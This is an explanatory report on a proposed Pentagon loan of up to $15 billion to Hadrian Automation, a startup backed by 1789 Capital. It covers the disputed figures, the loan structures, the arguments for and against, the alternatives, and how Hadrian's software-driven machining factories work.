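# The Proposed Pentagon Loan of up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation

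## What was reported about the loan

Hadrian Automation is a California company that builds and runs factories where software and robots make precision parts for weapons, submarines and aircraft. In November 2026 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported that the Pentagon was considering lending it $15 billion, which would be one of the largest loans the US government has ever made. Hadrian's investors include 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm where Donald Trump Jr., the president's eldest son, is a partner. The Pentagon has not announced any approval and disputes the $15 billion figure. Hadrian says the talks concern a group of manufacturers, not one company.

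Robert Faturechi and Aaron C. Davis broke the story on the evening of 24 November in ProPublica's *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr.* (2026), which cites both interviews and records for the $15 billion. According to Pentagon documents, Hadrian would use the money to build a dozen "automated factories" in partnership with other defense companies, and possibly commercial ones, to expand production of munitions, drones and other equipment. The documents also record doubts among Pentagon staff, including whether Hadrian could expand and hire fast enough. The warnings about taxpayers' money come from former Defense Department officials.

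Many other reports followed within days, but they did not independently confirm the $15 billion figure. International Business Times' *Trump Jr.-Linked Startup In Talks For Reported $15 Billion Pentagon Loan* (2026) and the defense trade press both credit ProPublica for it, so the figure has a single origin.

Dewey (2026), in *As Audits and Investigations Loom, the Pentagon Negotiates a $15B Loan*, adds submarine components to the list of products, which would fit Hadrian's existing work for the Navy. It is less clear whether the factories would ease the military's most urgent shortages. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have left it badly short of some munitions, but ProPublica could not establish that the plan was aimed at those shortages.

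A $15 billion loan split evenly among twelve factories would provide $1.25 billion for each. A rough comparison is Hadrian's plant in Cherokee, Alabama, which will mass-produce parts for nuclear submarines. According to the U.S. Navy's *Advanced Shipbuilding 'Factory of the Future' Opens in Alabama* (2026), the Navy put $900 million into the 2.2 million square foot site, and private investors put in $1.5 billion. If that $2.4 billion total is close to the normal cost, the new factories would have to be smaller or cheaper, or would need money from other sources.

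### The company, the lender and the investor

Chris Power founded Hadrian in 2020, according to *Pentagon Weighs Historic $15 Billion Loan to AI Defense Startup Hadrian* (Faisal, 2026); The Next Web (2026) gives the year as 2021. Hadrian (2025) describes its plants as "AI-powered factories", which some press reports shorten to "AI factory", a term that elsewhere usually means a data center. Hadrian's factories make physical parts, and software plans and directs much of the machining and inspection. The company has four sites totaling about three million square feet, by Faisal's account, and the federal government is effectively its only major customer.

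The money would come from the Office of Strategic Capital, a Pentagon office that dates from the Biden administration and lends to companies whose technologies or materials the government considers critical to national security. Dewey explains that venture capital is an expensive way to pay for factories, so the government lends cheaply to help the company grow, in the hope that private money and large contracts will follow. The office is new to large-scale lending. Morgan Lewis' *DoD Opens Loan Applications for $1 Billion in Funding for Critical Technologies* (2025) reports that the office opened applications for its loan program in January 2025. The reported loan to Hadrian would be up to fifteen times the $1 billion offered then. The office's director would have to approve the loan, according to *Pentagon Weighs Loan of Up to $15 Billion to Hadrian Automation* (2026), a summary on the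 hedge fund site HedgeCo.

Trump Jr. joined 1789 Capital as a partner in November 2024, after his father's election victory. The firm invested in Hadrian in 2025 and again in August 2026, when Hadrian credited it with "major participation" in the funding round. A spokesperson for the firm told Faturechi and Davis that it holds a "minority stake", but the firm has not disclosed the size. Trump Jr.'s lawyer denies that his client played any role in Hadrian's dealings with the government.

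### Loans, contracts and shares

News reports on defense startups tend to run several kinds of public money together, and the differences matter here.

With a direct loan, the government lends its own money and the borrower repays it with interest. With a loan guarantee, a private lender provides the money and the government promises to cover losses if the borrower fails to pay. Congress allowed the Office of Strategic Capital to do both. The Hill reported that the Pentagon agreed to make a $620 million direct loan to Vulcan Elements, a North Carolina startup that makes rare-earth magnets. When Hadrian raised money in July 2025, the package included a loan facility from private lenders for factory expansion, which Morgan Stanley arranged.

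A conditional commitment is an earlier step, in which the office agrees to lend only after the company meets certain conditions. The largest deal the office has announced under the Trump administration is a $1.5 billion conditional commitment in October 2026 to Wolfspeed, which makes silicon carbide for semiconductors. Newsroom America carried the department's announcement. Hadrian has not publicly reached the conditional commitment stage.

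Under a contract, the government buys parts or a service, and the company keeps the payment as long as it performs. The Navy's $900 million for the Alabama plant is this kind of arrangement. Faisal calls it a manufacturing contract and the U.S. Navy calls it an investment, but neither describes it as a loan. A company can have both a loan and contracts. The former officials who spoke to ProPublica worried that the government would lend Hadrian the money to grow and then presumably award it contracts, and that Hadrian could use the contract payments to repay the government.

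An equity stake is a share of the company. Investors who buy one have no right to get their money back, but they gain if the company's value rises. Hadrian's August funding round raised $1.37 billion in new equity, according to GovCon Wire's *Hadrian Secures $1.4B in Series D Funding Round*. A lender is owed repayment with interest but generally doesn't share in the company's gains. If the dozen factories were a great success, the government would collect its principal and interest, and the increase in Hadrian's value would go to the shareholders, including 1789 Capital. If they failed badly, the government could lose much of what it had lent.

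Governments sometimes attach warrants to a loan to claim part of the gain. Warrants give the holder a right to buy shares later at a set price. International Business Times UK reported that in the Vulcan deal, the Pentagon would receive warrants on top of its loan, while the Commerce Department separately committed $50 million for an equity stake. The office probably could not ask for shares in Hadrian in the same way. Mueller (2026), in *Congress rejected Pentagon office's equity power*, reported that Congress had already told the office it lacks the legal authority to seek equity stakes in private companies.

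A dual-use product or factory has both military and commercial uses. Congress barred the office from financing purely military projects, so the mention of "potentially commercial" partners in ProPublica's account matters. One Pentagon document also says that the factories could switch to commercial work, according to Raw Story's *Alarm bells as Don Jr.-linked startup could ink massive $15 billion Pentagon* (2026).

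### How large the loan would be for Hadrian

A company's valuation is the price of all its shares, assuming each is worth what the latest investors paid for theirs. Hadrian's was $7.87 billion in August 2026. If that figure includes the $1.37 billion the new investors paid, as such figures usually do, they bought roughly 17% of the company. JPMorgan's Strategic Investment Group anchored the funding round, and The Next Web noted that many of the other buyers were mainstream institutions, such as T. Rowe Price and Baillie Gifford, rather than specialist defense funds.

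The table sets the reported loan against that valuation and some other sums.

| Amount | Size | $15 billion as a multiple | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadrian's valuation, August 2026 | $7.87 billion | 1.9 | GovCon Wire |
| Hadrian's valuation, January 2026 | $1.6 billion | 9.4 | The Next Web |
| New equity in the August round | $1.37 billion | 10.9 | GovCon Wire |
| Conditional commitment to Wolfspeed | $1.5 billion | 10 | Newsroom America |
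| Navy money for the Alabama plant | $900 million | 16.7 | U.S. Navy |

Most reports described the loan as almost twice the value of the company. That is correct for Hadrian's August valuation, but the valuation had risen nearly fivefold since January, when the same loan would have been more than nine times the company's value. Nobody knows what investors would pay today.

Hadrian's valuation also reflects what investors expect it to earn in the future, not cash it has now. A lender cares more about what the company currently earns and what it could sell if it couldn't repay the loan. Still, the ratio gives a sense of who would carry the risk, since on paper the government would have almost twice as much money at stake in Hadrian as all its shareholders combined.

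The Pentagon office has made a loan this large relative to a company's valuation before. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) says that the $620 million loan to Vulcan Elements was twice that company's valuation. Hadrian's loan would differ in its amount, which could be about 24 times what Vulcan got.

### What the parties dispute

Nobody involved denies that there are talks, and everyone who has described them calls them preliminary. Accounts differ on the amount and the borrower, and only one side has said who proposed the loan.

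A Pentagon spokesperson disputed the $15 billion figure, but the accounts of that statement in Raw Story and International Business Times include no other figure. The objection is hard to weigh because it would be equally true if the loan were $14 billion or $4 billion. Some of the Pentagon's other remarks make a very small number seem unlikely. It said that it had agreed to other multibillion-dollar deals that it had not yet announced. *Pentagon Weighs a $15 BILLION Loan to Trump Family Company* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter, reports that the spokesperson also said the size of the deal was not extraordinary. If there are large unannounced deals, the claim that this loan would be ten times the office's previous largest holds only for publicly known deals.

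Hadrian said that ProPublica had mischaracterized the talks, and that the proposal involved a consortium of manufacturers from across American industry. The two accounts partly agree, because ProPublica had also reported that Hadrian would build the factories with other companies. It is still unclear who would owe the money. If Hadrian borrowed all of it and paid its partners for their work, Hadrian would owe the full amount and the comparison with its valuation would hold. If each manufacturer borrowed its own share, Hadrian's debt could be far smaller, and the comparison would mean very little. In the published versions of its reply, Hadrian does not name the other manufacturers or say how the money would be divided.

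Several reports say that Hadrian did not respond at all, but this is consistent with a later reply. Hadrian gave ProPublica no answer before publication, and Raw Story repeated this on the morning of 25 November. HedgeCo's summary the next day mentions no reply either. The earliest known account of one is Faisal's, on 27 November. A day later The Intellectualist (2026), in *Trump Jr.-Linked Startup Could Get $15 Billion Loan*, also wrote that the company described the talks as concerning a broader industrial partnership. Hadrian therefore most likely answered between the evening of 24 November and 27 November. Both accounts of the reply are secondhand and paraphrase the company, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the word "consortium".

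A White House official said that Hadrian approached the Pentagon about the loan, according to Raw Story's summary of the ProPublica article. That would be normal, because the office invites companies to apply. It would also differ from Vulcan's case, in which a White House adviser made the request, as ProPublica has reported. But the White House has an obvious interest in saying that Hadrian proposed the loan, and Hadrian, in its reply as reported, did not address the question, which a dated application would settle.

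The Pentagon said the talks were in their "early stages", and an administration official called the proposal "extremely early stage". It is unclear from either description how far the staff's review has got, though staff had evidently done enough to write down their concerns. When the trade publication Defense One republished the ProPublica article on 30 November, the headline was still *Startup tied to Donald Trump Jr. could get historic $15B Pentagon loan*. No announcement of an approval, a rejection or a different amount had surfaced by 6 December.

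## The arguments for and against the loan

The Pentagon has not published its reasons for considering the loan. The case for it has to come from what Hadrian's founder, Chris Power, has told Congress and reporters, and from what officials have said about the defense industry as a whole. It goes roughly like this:

1. The United States cannot make enough munitions and submarine parts.
2. It has too few skilled machinists and welders, and new ones take years to train.
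3. Highly automated factories are the quickest way around that shortage.
4. Venture capital is too expensive a way to pay for such factories.
5. Cheap government loans would close the gap, and private money would follow.

The evidence for the shortages is good, but the steps about automation and finance are more open to doubt. Even if all five steps are right, they are not enough to show that Hadrian should get the loan.

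### Too few weapons and too few workers

Michael Duffey, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, gave the official account in *On the State of the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), his written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in March. He wrote that the Navy's fleet had not grown although its shipbuilding budget had nearly doubled over two decades, and that F-35 fighter jets arrived an average of 238 days late. He also wrote that China accounted for nearly 30% of the world's manufacturing and the United States for 17%.

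The Pentagon wants large increases in missile production. Under a seven-year agreement, Lockheed Martin is supposed to raise its output of PAC-3 MSE interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles, from about 600 a year to 2,000. A separate agreement would quadruple the company's capacity to make THAAD interceptors.

The number of missiles the military has left is mostly secret and can't be inferred from the targets. Some of the starkest public estimates come from people with something to sell. In December 2024 Chris Brose, the chief strategy officer of the weapons maker Anduril, told a House committee that the country would run out of ammunition within a week in a war with China, as the Coalition for a Prosperous America reported. But the case that there is a shortage doesn't depend on his estimate. At Duffey's hearing, the committee's senior Democrat agreed that rebuilding the industry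 was a priority and said Congress and the administration "spoke in one voice" on it, according to the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Opening Statement (As Prepared)*.

The figures on labor are large but rough. Duffey counted more than 400,000 open jobs in defense manufacturing. Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary for industrial base policy, gave the same number in September 2026, according to Lopez in *Rebuilding Defense Industrial Base Requires Skilled Labor*. Duffey expected the industry to need four million workers over the next decade, whereas Cadenazzi thought unfilled jobs could reach 2.5 million. These forecasts may measure different things, and I would not put much weight on either. The count of open jobs also includes welders, pipefitters and engineers, so the shortage of machinists alone must be smaller.

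Power made the argument about training under oath in April 2025, at a House Oversight Committee hearing published as *Made in the USA* (2025). He said that most of the skilled workforce is in its late fifties or early sixties, and that training someone normally takes 10 to 20 years. The Pentagon runs some faster courses, however. Duffey said that one new national center should train 1,000 certified welders, machinists and quality inspectors a year. At that rate, the center alone would take 400 years to fill 400,000 jobs, but it is one of more than 70 workforce projects that the Pentagon funds. Cadenazzi said that the next generation of submarine builders is in middle school, which suggests a long wait.

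Power also claims, in an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Hadrian raises $260M led by Founders Fund and Lux Capital* (2025), that suppliers to the big defense contractors deliver on time only 60% of the time and run three to five months late on average. His figures may well be right, but Hadrian sells itself as the punctual alternative to those suppliers, so someone independent should check them.

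### Why automation

Power wants to address the labor shortage by reducing the need for skilled labor. He told Breaking Defense in July 2025 that he wants shipbuilding work to be "80 to 90 percent automated", with the remaining tasks simple enough for new workers to learn quickly (*Manufacturing startup Hadrian to expand to Arizona*). He testified that Hadrian takes 30 days to train people who have never set foot in a factory. If that is true, a new plant could open years before a training program produced enough machinists to staff a conventional one.

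He also told the subcommittee that shipbuilding officials often say they could have a billion dollars and still not find enough welders. This shortage is why supporters would rather spend on machines than on wages. The argument fits Hadrian less well because its business was machining. When Power raised the same problem in July 2025, the company was still planning its move into welding.

The Pentagon's position seems inconsistent. Cadenazzi told lawmakers that the trades offer hundreds of thousands of jobs that are safe from AI, but many of those jobs are not safe if software and robots can do 80 to 90% of the work. If the jobs are safe, automated factories will do little about the shortage. Both the claim about safe jobs and the 80 to 90% figure could be partly right, since cutting a metal part in a fixed machine is probably easier to automate than fitting pipes inside a hull, but then the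 loan would relieve only part of the shortage that supporters cite.

### Why a government loan

Factories are expensive, and investors who buy shares in startups expect high returns because many startups fail. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and earns $100 million a year. A lender charging 5% interest would take $50 million of that. A venture investor hoping for 25% a year would want $250 million, which the factory doesn't earn. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

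Selling shares also means giving up ownership. If Hadrian raised $15 billion in new equity at its August valuation of $7.87 billion, the new investors would own about two-thirds of the company. Power has therefore tried to split his funding by purpose. In 2025 he used equity for staff and product development, and debt for machines and buildings, according to TBPN Digest. *Beyond VC*, a newsletter from the investor Ad Astra Capital, quotes him as warning that startups of this kind must grow quickly so that they can raise capital cheaply, and that even six years is "just too slow".

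None of this is a reason for the government, rather than a bank, to make the loan. Morgan Stanley arranged a loan for Hadrian in 2025. A bank would presumably charge a high interest rate on a loan of this size to a young company with one major customer. When the government charges less, the risk of default remains, and taxpayers bear it.

The best economic argument for the loan is that a factory for missile parts may make the country safer, but a bank that financed it could not charge anyone for that safety. Private lenders will therefore finance less capacity than the country would want in a war, particularly if some of it would sit partly idle in peacetime. The Office of Strategic Capital gives a similar reason for its work, saying that it can support components and supply chains that the military needs but does not always pay for through its ordinary purchases.

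Lending also looks cheap in the federal budget. Congress would have to provide the full $15 billion if the government bought a dozen factories for that amount, but for a loan it has to provide only the credit subsidy, meaning the loan's expected long-run cost. If that cost were 10% of the loan, the subsidy would be $1.5 billion. In 2025 Congress gave the office authority to lend $200 billion and $1 billion for credit subsidies, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank. That is half a cent of subsidy for each dollar of lending authority, which is a very good deal if the borrowers repay but understates the cost if they don't.

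Supporters also expect public loans to attract private money. When the office was new, Breaking Defense reported its first director, Jason Rathje, as arguing that investors had neglected hardware because software paid better. That was reasonable then but is harder to apply to Hadrian now. Axios' *Hadrian raises $1.37B amid surging defense-production demand* (2026) describes enthusiasm for American factories spreading well beyond specialist investors. These investors put money into Hadrian before the government had agreed to lend to the company, though some may have hoped it would.

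A supporter can reply that $1.37 billion is less than a tenth of what a dozen factories would reportedly need. I think that's fair, and it means the argument for the loan has to rest on the plan's scale and speed, since Hadrian has shown it can raise private money for a smaller plan.

### Three different objections

Three groups of critics have different concerns about the loan, though news reports often present their criticisms together.

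ProPublica reported that Pentagon staff had doubts about Hadrian's hiring and expansion. These are practical concerns about one company, and someone could share them while agreeing that the country needs automated factories and that the government should lend money for them.

Former defense officials object to the size and structure of the deal. They think it would tie the company and the government together in a way that could conflict with long-standing guidance on protecting taxpayers' money (Kimmins, 2026, *Pentagon Plots Jaw-Dropping Deal for Don Jr.-Backed Firm*). The ban on financing purely military projects also raises a legal issue. One former official complained to ProPublica that some of the department's leaders regard the office as "a pot of money" to spend on deals outside its remit (cited in Erfan).

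Democratic lawmakers suspect favoritism toward companies that 1789 Capital has backed. They raised this concern about the loan to Vulcan Elements in a letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office published in June 2026. On 23 November, the day before ProPublica's article appeared, Representative Jamie Raskin wrote to Hadrian and three other companies to ask for documents. He is expected to chair the House Judiciary Committee from January. The Pentagon, 1789 Capital and Trump Jr.'s lawyer all deny that political connections played any part.

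Any one of these objections could be right while the others are wrong. Even if Hadrian can hire everyone it needs and its factories work perfectly, the ban on purely military projects would still apply, and it would be just as awkward that a partner is the president's son. Hadrian might also fail to find the workers even if the loan is lawful and nobody did anyone a favor. Favoritism would be weak evidence about the factories, since an official can help a friend by lending to a good company.

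The objections also call for different remedies. A smaller loan or a slower schedule would largely address the staff's concern. Commercial customers or different terms might satisfy the former officials. These changes would do little to satisfy Raskin, who wants to know who spoke to whom.

Evidence for one objection can also support another, though. If Pentagon leaders approved the full amount over their own staff's written doubts and did not explain why, favoritism would become a more plausible explanation. But leaders might also overrule cautious staff because they want more weapons sooner. Duffey told Congress that the department had put weapons buying on a "wartime footing", with a mandate to accept more risk.

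### Does the need for factories justify this loan?

If all five steps of the supporters' argument are accepted, they establish only that the government should lend for automated factories. Supporters would need to show a few more things to justify a $15 billion loan to Hadrian.

To increase weapons production, the factories would have to make parts that are scarce. Much of the money in Duffey's testimony goes to solid rocket motors, which propel missiles. The Pentagon announced a $1 billion investment in the missile business of L3Harris to expand motor production, and set aside another $250 million for the wider rocket motor industry. If a missile maker is waiting for rocket motors, more machined parts will not help it finish more missiles. Duffey also says that casting and forging, which shape metal by pouring it into molds or pressing it, must fill more than 122,000 jobs by 2028. Hadrian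 was planning to add castings in 2025, but its experience was in machining. The factories may be better suited to submarine production, since the Navy has already hired Hadrian to make submarine parts. For munitions, their usefulness depends on which parts are holding up production, and the public does not know which parts the dozen factories would make.

Hadrian would also have to be a better use of the money than other borrowers, and it has competitors. UNION is using venture capital to build a privately owned business in 155-millimeter artillery ammunition, as one of its executives explained at the Hudson Institute. The founder of Divergent 3D, which 3D-prints structural parts, testified at the same hearing as Power. Power doesn't seem to think one company is enough. A segment of his interview in Sourcery's *Hadrian Raises $260M Series C* is titled "Why America Needs 20 Hadrians".

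Hadrian has working plants, a large Navy contract and new money from mainstream investors, all of which count in its favor. Its expansion plan also predates the loan proposal. Power was already talking about "10 to 20 mega factories" in 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *How startup Hadrian plans to take over the defense manufacturing world*, the year before 1789 Capital invested. But Hadrian's revenue was just $3 million in 2023, and a long-standing ambition doesn't make it the best candidate. The Pentagon has published no comparison between Hadrian and other possible borrowers.

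Finally, the loan would have to pay for factories that would not otherwise be built. If private investors would have funded them anyway, the loan would mainly enrich Hadrian's shareholders. Investors might decline because they don't count the value of national security, which would be a good reason for a public loan. But they might also decline because they think the plan is too risky, in which case the government should probably listen to them.

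### Other ways to spend the money

The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital could lend to Hadrian in stages. It would lend for a few factories, check whether they had hired enough people and delivered good parts, and then decide about the rest. The office's director, David Lorch, said it was focusing on loans "principally between $1 billion and $5 billion", according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Office Of Strategic Capital Expanding*. The reported loan is three times the top of that range, but dividing it evenly among the factories gives $1.25 billion each, which is within the range. A first stage could be smaller still, since Hadrian planned to spend $200 million on its Arizona plant.

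The drawback is time. Power says Hadrian took about five quarters to scale up its plant in Torrance, California. If the office lent for three factories at a time and waited five quarters between groups, the waiting alone would add nearly four years. The office could shorten the wait by judging each group on early results. I think lending in stages is the most attractive alternative, because it keeps nearly everything supporters want and would directly answer the staff's doubts. The reported loan might already work this way, since lenders often pay out large loans in installments and the terms under discussion are not public.

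Another option is to spread the money over several borrowers, so that one company's failure would cost less. The office already lends to many firms. Dewey lists $820 million for the drone maker Performance Drone Works, $450 million for its rival Neros and $500 million for the rare-earth company Phoenix Tailings, among others. Together with the loans to Vulcan, Wolfspeed and MP Materials, another rare-earth company, these come to about $4 billion, or just over a quarter of the amount reported for Hadrian. If Hadrian's talk of a consortium means that each manufacturer would borrow its own share, the proposal would spread the money more than the headlines suggest.

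Making many small loans takes a lot of work. The office also lends through private investment funds, and one of them, Mare Liberum, went through about ten months of vetting for a loan of up to $150 million (Fortune, 2026). It was one of 23 firms that the office chose from more than 386 applicants. Lending $15 billion this way would take a hundred loans of that size. In September 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation had heard that the office might still have fewer than ten employees. The office has grown since then, and the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon had brought in "a small army of bankers, consultants and hired specialists" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026). Still, an office that plans to lend more than $200 billion has a reason to prefer big loans, whether or not they are better for the public.

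With purchase contracts, the government would promise to buy parts over several years, and the company would raise the money for its factories. Duffey favors this approach for munitions, arguing that steady orders give manufacturers a reason to invest. The Pentagon pays for what it receives, so the company and its lenders bear most of the loss if a factory falls short. Contracts can also attract private money, as the Navy's did for the Alabama plant. They work best for a company like Lockheed Martin, which can borrow cheaply. A startup may have orders but lack the cash to build. Congress also has to provide the full price of whatever the military buys.

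The Pentagon could also help existing suppliers expand. Between January 2025 and March 2026, it put $149 million into eight recipients that make rocket motors or their components, an average of less than $19 million each. Congress provided another $2.7 billion to speed up munitions production, and Duffey expected production capacity for 155-millimeter shells to double within a year. That weakens the claim that new automated factories are the quickest remedy, at least for artillery shells.

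Power objects to relying on existing suppliers because many are small shops whose owners are close to retirement. In 2022 he estimated that the average owner was about 60, according to Buteau's *Lessons from Chris Power*. He likes to say that a fighter jet can depend on "one guy named Bob" who knows how to make a certain component and has never written it down. New machines would not help if Bob retired and nobody replaced him. A new factory, however, would first have to learn how to make the component, which Bob can already do.

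These options can be combined, and the Pentagon is already using most of them. It would need to explain why the next $15 billion should go into one loan. By May 2026, its investment office had provided only $1.25 billion in direct and conditional financing to all its borrowers combined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Investment Office Would Expand Reach With Funding Boost* (2026).

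### Where the two sides disagree

Supporters and critics mostly agree that the country needs more capacity to make weapons. Their disagreement about this loan comes down to five questions:

1. Do Hadrian's factories work as well as the company claims?
2. Can Hadrian build and staff a dozen more of them fast enough?
3. Does the law allow the Office of Strategic Capital to make a loan like this?
4. Could Hadrian repay it?
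5. Did the company's tie to Donald Trump Jr. influence the Pentagon?

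## How Hadrian's factories work

Hadrian runs its factories with software called Opus. According to the newsletter Defense Tech Signals, Opus handles the routine work around each part, such as machine programming, inspection, scheduling and paperwork, and leaves the exceptions to people. Most of this is believable, because other companies and researchers have automated at least some of the same steps. There is much less evidence for Hadrian's figures on speed, cost and training, and ProPublica called the company's track record "largely untested".

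In a factory like this, the label "AI" covers both conventional automation and machine learning. Conventional automation follows rules and calculations that people wrote, such as those that make a robot arm carry a block of metal from a shelf to a machine the same way every time. Machine learning finds patterns in examples, such as thousands of drawings that people have already labeled. Hadrian does not appear to have said publicly which parts of Opus use machine learning. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Hadrian CEO Chris Power on autonomous factories, the US manufacturing deficit* (2025), Power said that the company trains its own models on data from its factory floor because US arms-export rules keep almost all such data from the public.

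The most detailed description of the process is in *Hadrian*, a profile by Rudansky, Harrison and Senthil that Contrary Research last updated in October 2025. The profile relies heavily on the company and on interviews with Power, some from 2024, so parts of it may be out of date.

### From the drawing to a price

Suppose an aerospace company wants twenty aluminum brackets. It sends Hadrian a 3D computer model, a PDF or, for an old aircraft, a hand-drawn blueprint. The design shows the bracket's shape and its tolerances, meaning how much each dimension may differ from the ideal. A hole might have to be 10 millimeters wide, give or take 0.01 millimeters.

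In an ordinary shop, an experienced machinist or estimator reads the drawing, decides whether the shop can make the part, and works out a price from the material and hours required. Hadrian told Breaking Defense in 2024 that its AI software turns old blueprints into digital ones. Another program then produces a price, a delivery date and a recommendation on whether to take the order. In February 2024, four manufacturing engineers were still reviewing customers' drawings, using this program.

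Machine learning suits this job because drawings vary too much for simple rules. *From Drawings to Decisions* (2025) describes a method in which one model finds the annotations on a drawing, including those at an angle, and a second model, which can process both images and text, converts them into structured data. Mistakes at this stage can lead to defective parts and wrong machine setups, according to the paper. If the software misreads one decimal point, the factory could make twenty brackets with the same error, and an inspection that used the same misread number would pass them all. A person should probably check the tolerances of any part that matters for safety.

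### Planning the cuts

In an ordinary shop, a programmer then uses computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software to decide which tools will cut the bracket, in what order, from which sides and how fast. The result is G-code, the list of movements that the cutting machine follows.

*Can AI help America make stuff again?* (Kahn, 2025) reported that programming one part took from 90 minutes to a full day at MSP Manufacturing, an Indiana company that makes aircraft parts. Hadrian's software generates the G-code from the customer's files, and Rudansky and colleagues put the programming time at a couple of hours. That is no faster than MSP's quickest jobs, although Hadrian's parts may be more complicated.

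MSP has since cut its programming time with software from CloudNC, a London startup. For one part that used to take 90 minutes to program, the software wrote a program in seven minutes and an employee spent another 15 refining it, about two-thirds of the new total. This is one example from a satisfied customer, but it is a useful comparison because MSP is an independent shop that paid for the product. MSP doesn't let its operators use the software for a part until they have experience making one on their own, whereas Hadrian wants to give its software to people who have never worked in a factory.

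The best recent test of automated planning is *MillBill* (2026), published in November. The system took 100 parts from GrabCAD, a website where engineers share designs, and planned how to cut each one on a three-axis milling machine. It worked in four steps:

1. A small neural network identified features such as holes, slots and pockets.
2. Conventional software chose the sides to cut from and drew up a standard plan.
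3. A language model revised the order of operations, the tools and the cutting speeds.
4. Conventional software calculated the tool's path, simulated the cutting and returned any errors to the language model for another try.

In simulation, *MillBill* cut an average of 97.4% of the surface to within 0.1 millimeters of the design. A rival system, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote its own geometry code, reached 94.3%. Without any language model, *MillBill* reached 97.0%, so the language model added less than half a percentage point and most of the accuracy came from conventional geometry. This suggests that a good automated factory could use rather little of what most people now call AI. The language model was also small enough to run on a company's own computers, which matters to defense manufacturers that cannot send secret designs to an outside provider.

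These percentages refer to surface area, not to the share of parts that a customer would accept. A bracket is scrap if the error is in a bolt hole, even if 97% of its surface is correct. And 0.1 millimeters is 100 microns, roughly the width of a human hair. A TechCrunch article that doclrogers reposted says the parts Hadrian targets often need tolerances down to the micron level.

Systems that rely more on machine learning have done less well on the details. *Boundary Representation-Driven Graph Transformer Modeling for Machining Operation Sequencing* (2026) tested a model that predicts the order of operations directly from a part's shape. On 2,991 computer-generated parts, it got 95% of the main operations right but only 64% of the sub-operations. A programmer would have to correct many of those plans before machining.

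A correct list of operations can still produce a wrong part. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CNCGEN*, trained a system on jobs drawn from a collection of about 50,000 computer-generated machining jobs, and also tested it on 800 records of real jobs. It removed material more accurately than an earlier system. When it could not account for the metal left by earlier cuts, it chose nearly the same operations but removed material much less accurately. The researchers measured removed material on a grid of 4-millimeter cells, which can show whether a part has roughly the right shape but not whether it would fit in an aircraft.

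Language models that write G-code themselves have improved quickly. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an older test in which GPT-4 could handle only simple operations such as drilling. But a program that is nearly right can still drive a tool into the part or the machine. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) notes that reliable G-code still takes deep technical knowledge and manual debugging, even with advanced software. Researchers are now working on automatic checks. One system judged a tool's path by how similar it was to paths known to be safe, and *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) proposes adding a formal mathematical layer that would guarantee safety.

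It is therefore plausible that Opus can plan ordinary parts with some human correction, but there is no public proof that it can plan the most demanding parts without an expert.

Power argues that a company selling only software could never solve this problem, because it wouldn't know which tools a factory has or how its machines behave. CloudNC's founder, Theo Saville, partly agrees. He told Kahn that each factory keeps its data to itself and that almost none record the approaches that failed. CloudNC runs its own 15-person factory to collect this information, and sells the resulting software to hundreds of customers. The need for data is therefore a good reason for Hadrian to run one factory, but a weak reason to run a dozen more.

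### Holding and cutting the metal

A machine can cut accurately only if the metal stays still, so someone has to design or choose a fixture, the set of clamps and supports that holds the block. The fixture must grip the metal firmly without bending it and leave room for the tool. To cut the other side of the bracket, a worker or robot usually has to turn it over and clamp it again, and a small error in its new position will shift every later cut. In an ordinary shop, securing the metal properly is one of the main things a machinist learns from experience.

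Hadrian uses robot arms to move material and to hold it during some cutting. Power says that the only manual job left is to "put the block of metal on and press go". That describes the technician's job, but somebody still has to design the setup first. *MillBill* checks whether a tool and its holder can reach each area, but it simulates only the tool's movement, so it cannot show whether a part would slip, bend or vibrate. Holding the part has the least public evidence of any step.

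The cutting has been automatic for decades, since CNC machines follow the G-code. Hadrian buys its machines from Hermle, a German manufacturer, among others. The machinist's skill lies in noticing what the program didn't anticipate, such as tool wear. Power says that each of Hadrian's parts needs between 40 and 200 different cutting tools. A skilled machinist looks at a worn tool, judges that it has lost perhaps five microns, and enters a correction. Hadrian scans every tool beforehand, and a laser measures it again at each tool change, so that software can make the correction.

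This is one of the more convincing parts of Hadrian's account, because the method needs only careful measurement and arithmetic and replaces a judgment that people make by eye. It works better in a factory with many identical machines. Power says software for forty different machines would be impossibly complicated, which is why Hadrian builds new factories instead of modernizing old ones.

Power says the machines also run unattended at night, after everyone leaves at about 5:30. They draw on a store of raw material and finished parts that some employees call "the big parking lot". Running unattended raises output at little extra cost, since the expensive machines would otherwise sit idle. But a machine could repeat the same mistake until morning, so the benefit depends on how reliably the system detects errors and stops.

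### Measuring and keeping records

After the bracket is cut, a coordinate measuring machine (CMM) records the positions of many points on it, and the machine's software compares them with the design. In an ordinary shop, an inspector decides which points to measure, writes the measuring program and interprets the results.

Hadrian has automated the running of its coordinate measuring machines (CMMs) more than the preparation for it. *CMM Programmer*, a Hadrian job advertisement, describes fully automated measuring cells that can run unattended, but the person hired would write the measuring programs, interpret the tolerances, resolve discrepancies in the drawings and design the fixtures. Applicants need at least two years of CMM programming experience and must have worked in a machine shop.

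Automated measurement isn't unique to Hadrian. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Intelligent, Rapid, and Optimized Dimensional Inspection (IRODI)* describes a system that combines inspection hardware with software and works with the measuring tools a factory already has. So the technology is plausible, but an expert still has to decide what counts as a good measurement of a new part.

Quality control and finishing can take up to 90% of the time a customer waits, according to Rudansky and colleagues. At that upper limit, a factory that cut the brackets instantly would shorten the wait by only a tenth, so Hadrian would have to get most of its time savings from inspection, finishing and administration.

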